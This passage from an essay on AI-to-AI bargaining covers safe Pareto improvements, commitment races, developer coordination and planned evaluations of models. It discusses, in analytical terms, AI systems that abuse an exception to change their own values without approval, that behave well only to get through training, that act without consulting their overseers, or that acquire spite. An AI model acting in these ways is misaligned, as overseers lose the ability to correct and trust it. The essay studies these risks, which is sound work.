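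But participation independence may not be enough. In the 60–40 game without a fallback, suppose A and B each think there is a 30% chance that the other will demand 60. Demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 on average and demanding 40 is worth 47, so both demand 40 and get 50 each. Now suppose each expects a clash to give it 40 instead of 10. Demanding 60 is then worth 54 on average, so both demand 60 and get 40 each. Both get their guaranteed minimum, but each gets 10 less than if neither had expected a fallback.

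Both agents satisfied participation independence, since each would have demanded 60 whether or not the other actually took part. But each raised its demand because it expected the other to take part. A stricter condition, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. He is unsure whether agents should insist on this condition, though the example suggests they have good reason to care about it.

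A might meet the stricter condition by adopting a surrogate goal before making any demands. Its successor would then set its demands while caring about the threats it might face, so it would have no reason to become reckless. If A instead set its demands first, knowing that threats would soon be harmless to it, it might demand too much.

Oesterheld has raised another difficulty with his own proposal, which he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. The original argument compares the new instructions only with the default ones, so it doesn't show that a party would prefer the new instructions to all its other options.

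In the desert example, suppose the commissions are equally likely to clash, give the desert to A, or give it to B. The default is then worth (−3 + 2 + 0) / 3 = −0.33 to A, and the safe Pareto improvement is worth (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1. But A could publicly order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert no matter what. If B's commission saw this order and gave way, A would get 2. B could reason the same way, which would bring back the race to commit.

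DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by adding a fallback to any program an agent might want to use, including a very aggressive one. An agent that prefers to make an unconditional demand can keep that demand and still gain from a fallback if the demand fails. This is a better answer than comparing the fallback with a single default, but it still relies on all the assumptions about beliefs and readable programs.

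### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require anyone to inspect an AI system's internal reasoning. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by observing the parties' actions. A court could enforce such a promise, or a party might keep it to protect its reputation.

Their main tool is a token game, in which the players write down moves that have no effect by themselves. The players commit beforehand to real actions that depend on the result. In one example, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim it with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. If both send their navies, they fight a war and each gets −10. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2.

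The countries could instead write "navy" or "announcement" on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", a public lottery decides which of them gets the whole passage, including the part inside the other's territory. The lottery favours the country that wrote "navy" by two to one. Controlling the whole passage is worth 8 and losing it is worth −1, so the lottery is worth 5 to the favoured country and 2 to the other. If both write "announcement", a similar arrangement gives each 3.2 instead of 2. If both write "navy", another lottery gives them some chance of avoiding the war.

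The countries face the same kind of choice as before, so they should write "navy" exactly as often as they would have sent their ships. Every result is at least as good for both, and most are better. They can also play the token game themselves, so nobody has to verify the aims of a representative. But they must carry out the agreed action even when they dislike the lottery's result, which is again a commitment problem.

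Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises never to use certain options, a form of disarmament. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. For token games with lotteries, a computer can answer this question efficiently.

### How often an improvement exists, and who gains

In many games, token games alone can't help. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds promises to destroy some of one's own gains, to pay the other player, or to trade with an outsider.

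One version of Chicken shows how the trade with an outsider works. A crash is worth −9 to each driver, and every other result is worth 6 to the two of them together. The drivers sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose to go straight in a token game. If they both do, then instead of crashing they take a result worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with −18, the same as a crash. They have the same reasons for caution as before, but the outsider receives what a crash would have destroyed. If each driver goes straight one time in six, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, and the drivers share that price however the game turns out.

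This can help in almost any game where the players' total gains vary between outcomes. But the outsider must have no influence over the game, since it profits when both drivers go straight. The drivers must also be able to pay. That may be realistic in a trade dispute, but an AI system can't easily hand over something that a buyer values as much as the system values its own survival.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often the other methods work by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. Changing representatives' instructions, as in the desert example, produced a safe Pareto improvement in 6.4% of games. Plain token games did so in 9.0%, token games with promises to destroy gains in 10.6%, and token games with payments in 46.3%.

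Payments therefore let the approach apply much more widely, but 71% of the improvements they allowed could help only one player. In another version of Chicken, for example, the best improvement raises one driver's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and leaves the other's unchanged. The second driver loses nothing by agreeing but has no selfish reason to do so, and may hold out for a share of the gain.

Even when both players can gain, they may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and payments make it harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at the games in which the players preferred different improvements. With token games and payments, if one player got its favourite, the other got on average 8.6% of the most it could have gained. A compromise based on the Nash bargaining solution gave each player about 62%. When the players could only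 change their representatives' instructions, the less favoured player got 46%, though such disagreements arose in 0.2% of all games.

Random games are a poor guide to how often AI systems would face disputes of each kind. The calculations also assume that players can pay each other any amount without loss, and that both know what each improvement is worth to the other. Real parties could exaggerate how well they expected to do without an improvement. Giving way over which improvement to adopt is less dangerous than giving way in the original dispute, because even the less favoured player does no worse than it would have without any improvement. But a player that knows this about its opponent has a reason to insist on its own favourite, and if both insist, they play the original game without an improvement.

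## Whether AI systems would cooperate without special effort

A fallback agreement can help only if both sides use it. Many people who write about advanced AI expect that capable systems would do so, or find something better, without any help. They reason that fighting destroys things both sides want, so a system that is very good at achieving its goals should also be very good at avoiding fights.

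In an early argument of this kind, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems to two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. They can also merge, which avoids some of these losses but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners instead of for themselves. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, because they could create a third system to pursue their combined goals. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai predicted that AI systems would coordinate more easily than people can, and on a larger scale.

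People often fail to cooperate because they can't enforce a deal, even when its terms are obvious. The staff of a large company might all gain if everyone stopped shirking and fighting over who controls what, but nobody can make the others keep an agreement to do so. If most failures to cooperate are like this, AI systems that can inspect each other's code might avoid most of them.

Optimists also expect AI systems to be better than people at bargaining theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* attributes one version of this view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that since clever agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, there is probably also a solution to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. The essay also quotes a writer named Udell, who argues that an agent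 that rushes to bind itself could win a commitment race only by accident, because it acts before it understands why binding itself is useful. A commenter on the essay asked why researchers don't leave these problems to future superintelligences, which will have strong reasons to solve them and will know their strategic situation directly.

If developers can make even one AI system loyal to its owner, the owner could ask it to design others that cooperate well. Some alignment researchers add that an uncooperative system has a reason to make itself cooperative if it thinks its rivals might do the same.

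### How much the two sides disagree

DiGiovanni, who has written many of the replies to these arguments, also thinks that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he objects only to particular arguments for this conclusion and to how confidently people hold it. In his research agenda, he likewise expects AI systems to use fallback agreements by default, but says this is arguably "not overwhelmingly likely".

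The dispute is therefore about the size of the remaining risk. Suppose that when demands clash, capable systems would use a fallback 90% of the time without help. Research that raised this to 95% would halve the number of full conflicts. If the figure were already 99.9%, research could prevent at most one full conflict per 1,000 clashes. DiGiovanni gives no number, but he argues that the stakes are high enough to justify work on making cooperation more likely, even if it is already likely.

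### Merging still needs terms

Merging could make a deal between two systems easier to enforce. But like the two companies' systems in the opening example, they would still have to agree on terms, in this case how much weight the new system gives to each one's goals.

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai noticed a different limit in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). Two rational AI systems may refuse to merge into a rational one, yet agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory.

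For example, suppose A and B want to use the same machine for different projects, and it can run only one. A merged system would have a 55% chance of completing A's project or a 50% chance of completing B's. If it valued the projects equally, it would always choose A's, so B would refuse to merge. Both might accept a system that tossed a coin to choose the project. But a coin toss would give a 52.5% chance of success on average, which is lower than 55%, so a system that maximised its expected results would never toss the coin. A and B could toss it before they merge, but then the loser would have to keep its promise to accept the result.

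Human control may also make cooperation harder. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* warns that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it apparently can't merge with one that doesn't. The same problem arises if both accept human control but in different ways. Developers who keep their systems under control may therefore prevent them from merging, the easiest way to cooperate. Dai worried that such systems would be less competitive, which could put pressure on developers to give up some of that control.

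### Problems that greater ability may not solve

DiGiovanni describes a prisoner's dilemma as a problem posed by nature, which better technology can solve. In this account, a bargaining problem is harder because it is posed by another agent that is also getting more capable. If one agent gets better at predicting another, the other may also get better at hiding its plans. A solution to the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence that a bargaining problem like the ultimatum game can be solved.

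Udell's point about hasty agents has a similar weakness. An agent that binds itself for a bad reason is still bound, and its rival still has to give way or fight. Careful agents may also join a commitment race, for the reasons given earlier.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI systems could face incompatibility problems "all the way down". Suppose two systems disagree about how to split some computing power and try to settle this by choosing a rule of fairness. Different rules, such as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, can favour different sides, so the systems would disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the split. They could look for a procedure for choosing the rule, but each procedure would also favour one of them.

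Torges admits that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to stop this regress. They might look together for principles that both sides can accept, much as people do. But he sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that reason this way.

Experience may not correct bad bargaining habits. DiGiovanni notes that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, because an agent judges its choices by the theory it already holds. Suppose an agent makes a cautious demand because it thinks similar agents will choose as it does, and its opponent then takes the larger share. The agent can still conclude that caution was the best policy. A bolder agent that ends up in a fight can likewise conclude that it took a good gamble and was unlucky. The attitudes of early systems, or of the people who train them, could therefore persist in later systems even if nobody locks those attitudes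 in.

Mistaken beliefs about other agents can last for a similar reason. If every rival has given way to a system's threats, the system has never seen what happens when one refuses. Two systems could agree about everything that has happened and still expect very different results from the next threat. Torges suggests these differences could come from random settings at the start of training or from the partners a system happened to train with.

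DiGiovanni gave some of these reasons in reply to the commenter who wanted to leave the problems to AI systems. He agreed that researchers can safely leave some of the problems to them, but thought it complacent to assume that early systems would reason about commitment races better than people who specialise in them. People could also make bad decisions about commitments before AI systems can advise them, and then build those decisions into the systems.

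### Lock-out

In the agenda, lock-out means losing the option to use a fallback agreement. A well-meant safety rule could cause it. For example, developers might forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from what they intended. Adopting a surrogate goal, which gives threats a harmless target, would be a change of values. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, and its later conflicts would be more destructive than necessary.

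DiGiovanni suggests adding an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot check with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the system would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, so a system with bad goals could abuse it. Developers would need to write the exception narrowly.

A system's rival can also become unwilling to agree to a fallback that the system is still able to use. For example, if the system adopts a surrogate goal only after making its demands, its rival may suspect that it demanded more because it expected to be protected. But developers can't avoid every such problem by delaying all commitments, because a system that waits too long could lose the option of a fallback if agreeing on one is harder once one side has moved.

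A conflict might also start before anyone has built fallbacks. DiGiovanni emphasizes this danger less, partly because developers are more likely to agree to keep an option open than to prioritize fallback agreements.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models make these mistakes. The tests will look for models that:

- recommend commitments that could rule out a fallback, including when a user asks for one;
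- fail to suggest a fallback when one would clearly help;
- misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, even with a definition in front of them;
- reject a fallback because of muddled reasoning about the other side's incentives;
- treat disputed parts of the theory as settled;
- make a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The researchers will start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to other agents. After that, they plan to use richer simulations, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. They also want to test whether models do better when given reading material on the subject. If so, AI companies might prevent many mistakes by including good explanations in the training data.

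Results so far are limited. The April 2026 agenda gives the informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the group has posted a brief report on its initial tests and is building a benchmark of how well models understand the theory. The update gives no failure rates and says a staff shortage is holding the work back.

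Even good results would need careful interpretation. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he doesn't know how well findings about current models will apply to future ones. Trying to fix the failures could also have large side effects. For instance, a model trained to be wary of commitments might delay one that would have made a fallback possible. The tests therefore target specific errors rather than a model's general style of bargaining.

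### Whether loyal AI systems would be enough

Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to show why good intentions may not prevent a disaster. The American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred to surrender completely, but they still came close to war. Torges argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have reached a peaceful outcome.

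The Center on Long-Term Risk examined this question in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?*, the last essay in the 2022 series by Clifton and colleagues. The essay is about conflicts that a system's overseers would not have endorsed, on reflection, when they deployed it. Two intent-aligned systems, meaning systems that try to do what their overseers want, would start such a conflict only if at least one of them lacked some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstood what its overseers want. Consulting the overseers would also have to fail to prevent the conflict.

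Consultation is a strong safeguard. A loyal system should check with its overseers before it does anything irreversible, and few overseers would knowingly approve a disastrous war. But it could still fail in several situations:

- A crisis may move too fast for anyone to ask, or the overseers may be dead or out of contact.
- Overseers may have told the system to stop asking because their rivals' systems act without waiting for approval.
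- A human veto can make a threat less believable, so a government that wants its threats to work has a reason to give the veto up.
- The system may ask about the final decision but not about earlier steps, such as closing a communication channel, that leave no good options.

The system may also model the wrong preferences. The 2022 essay distinguishes what overseers think of a particular outcome, such as how bad a certain war would be, from how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. A system could accurately model how much its overseers fear a war and still handle threats using a method they would have rejected if they had understood it.

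The essay concedes that loyal AI assistants could do much of the research on preventing conflict, and probably much faster than people can, so it recommends giving low priority to questions that can wait for them. In the meantime, it proposes work on how to stop loyal systems from locking in bad commitments, including a manual for overseers. This division of labour is sensible because an assistant that arrives after its owner has made a binding threat may be unable to withdraw it, even if the assistant can explain why the threat was a mistake.

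### How training could produce spite

AI systems might also want to hurt each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Spite makes war seem less bad, as described earlier, and also makes winning more satisfying. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* adds that spite could stop aligned systems from forming alliances to deter misaligned ones.

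Competitive training is one way AI systems could come to like harming each other. Suppose two AI systems work in the same environment, and their developers keep whichever scores higher. With the same effort, a system can either raise its own score by 5 points or lower the other's by 8. Lowering the other's score does more for the system's relative position, so over many rounds the developers may select systems that like doing harm. If the developers instead compared each system's score with a fixed standard, this pressure would disappear.

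The 2022 essay argues that developers could remove this pressure even if they had failed to align the systems and didn't know what goals the systems would have. It draws an analogy to human evolution, where an observer might not have guessed what in particular people would care about, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

This method has to work early, because once a system understands that it is being trained and behaves well only to get through training, rewards may no longer change what it wants. A grudge against one training partner would matter less than a general wish to harm rivals. According to the essay, the general wish is more likely if a system trains in several competitive environments, because "work out what the other side wants and prevent it" is simpler than a separate rule for each opponent.

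According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, removing spite could also have a drawback, because misaligned rivals may offer worse deals to aligned systems that seem less spiteful. The report describes reducing spite as only moderately more likely to do good than harm. The research it proposes includes punishment policies that let a system deter attacks without making it vengeful. The Center on Long-Term Risk would value this work differently if it knew whether the goals a system acquires early in training still shape its behaviour much later.

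### Whether developers would coordinate first

Torges thinks separate development is an important reason AI systems might fail to cooperate. A system that fails to reach agreements in training tends to earn less reward, so it learns to reach them with its training partners, but a rival's system may have learned different habits. Developers could try to make their systems compatible before the systems bargain.

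People show some signs of cooperating less when their ideas of fairness differ. Torges cites a study in which university students in Western countries typically offered 42% to 48% of the money in ultimatum games, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. In most studies of games played across cultures, people cooperated less than they did within their own culture, but distrust of strangers could also explain that.

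Torges models the developers' choice as a game in which both want to match but prefer different standards. A standard here could be a common set of instructions for the people who rate a model's behaviour in negotiations. With invented numbers, and A's payoff first, the game looks like this:

| | B chooses standard X | B chooses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses standard X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
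| **A chooses standard Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If A visibly chooses X first, B follows, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing. If they choose at the same time, they may pick different standards. For instance, if each picks its own favourite 60% of the time, this happens 52% of the time.

Repeated choices don't guarantee that developers will agree on a standard. Suppose A and B will each release ten systems, and A can accept B's standard, Y, from the start for a total payoff of 20. A could instead insist on X for the first release, then switch to Y if B doesn't give in. Holding out is worth 27 to A if B gives in after one release and 18 if it doesn't, so A should hold out if it thinks B's chance of giving in is above about 22%. B can make the same calculation, and the systems they release while holding out might be the ones that fight.

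Torges compares a close race to the version of the game in which both developers choose at once, since each may settle on its design before seeing the other's. In this model, coordination is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and then the leader may become dominant anyway. But once developers have agreed on a standard, neither gains by abandoning it, so the agreement needs little enforcement.

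Developers also have an advantage over their future systems because they know less. If each thinks X and Y are equally likely to favour it, both standards are worth 2.5 to each developer. They then only need to choose the same one, which they can do by talking. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a slightly larger share. The advantage of knowing less may not last, though, because developers could soon ask their AI systems which standard would serve them best.

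The developers could also build a single system together. This would remove the need for bargaining between systems, and Torges thinks it would be harder to back out of than a shared standard. But he suspects that most developers would prefer separate, compatible systems, because combining two organisations is difficult. He knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem. Joint projects such as the International Space Station and the particle physics laboratory CERN mainly pooled money or expertise. He is more hopeful about a few private developers who understand how much is at stake.

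Developers who don't know about the problem might still solve it by accident. Two companies could find that their early systems negotiate badly with each other and adjust them until they cooperate, or both could buy the same bargaining software from a third company. Torges suggests tournaments between systems from different developers to help this process. Regulators could also require each new system to pass tests against existing ones, which would push later developers to adapt their systems to the first developer's. However, the first developer could then choose the standard that suited it best, so the rule might intensify the race to release a system.
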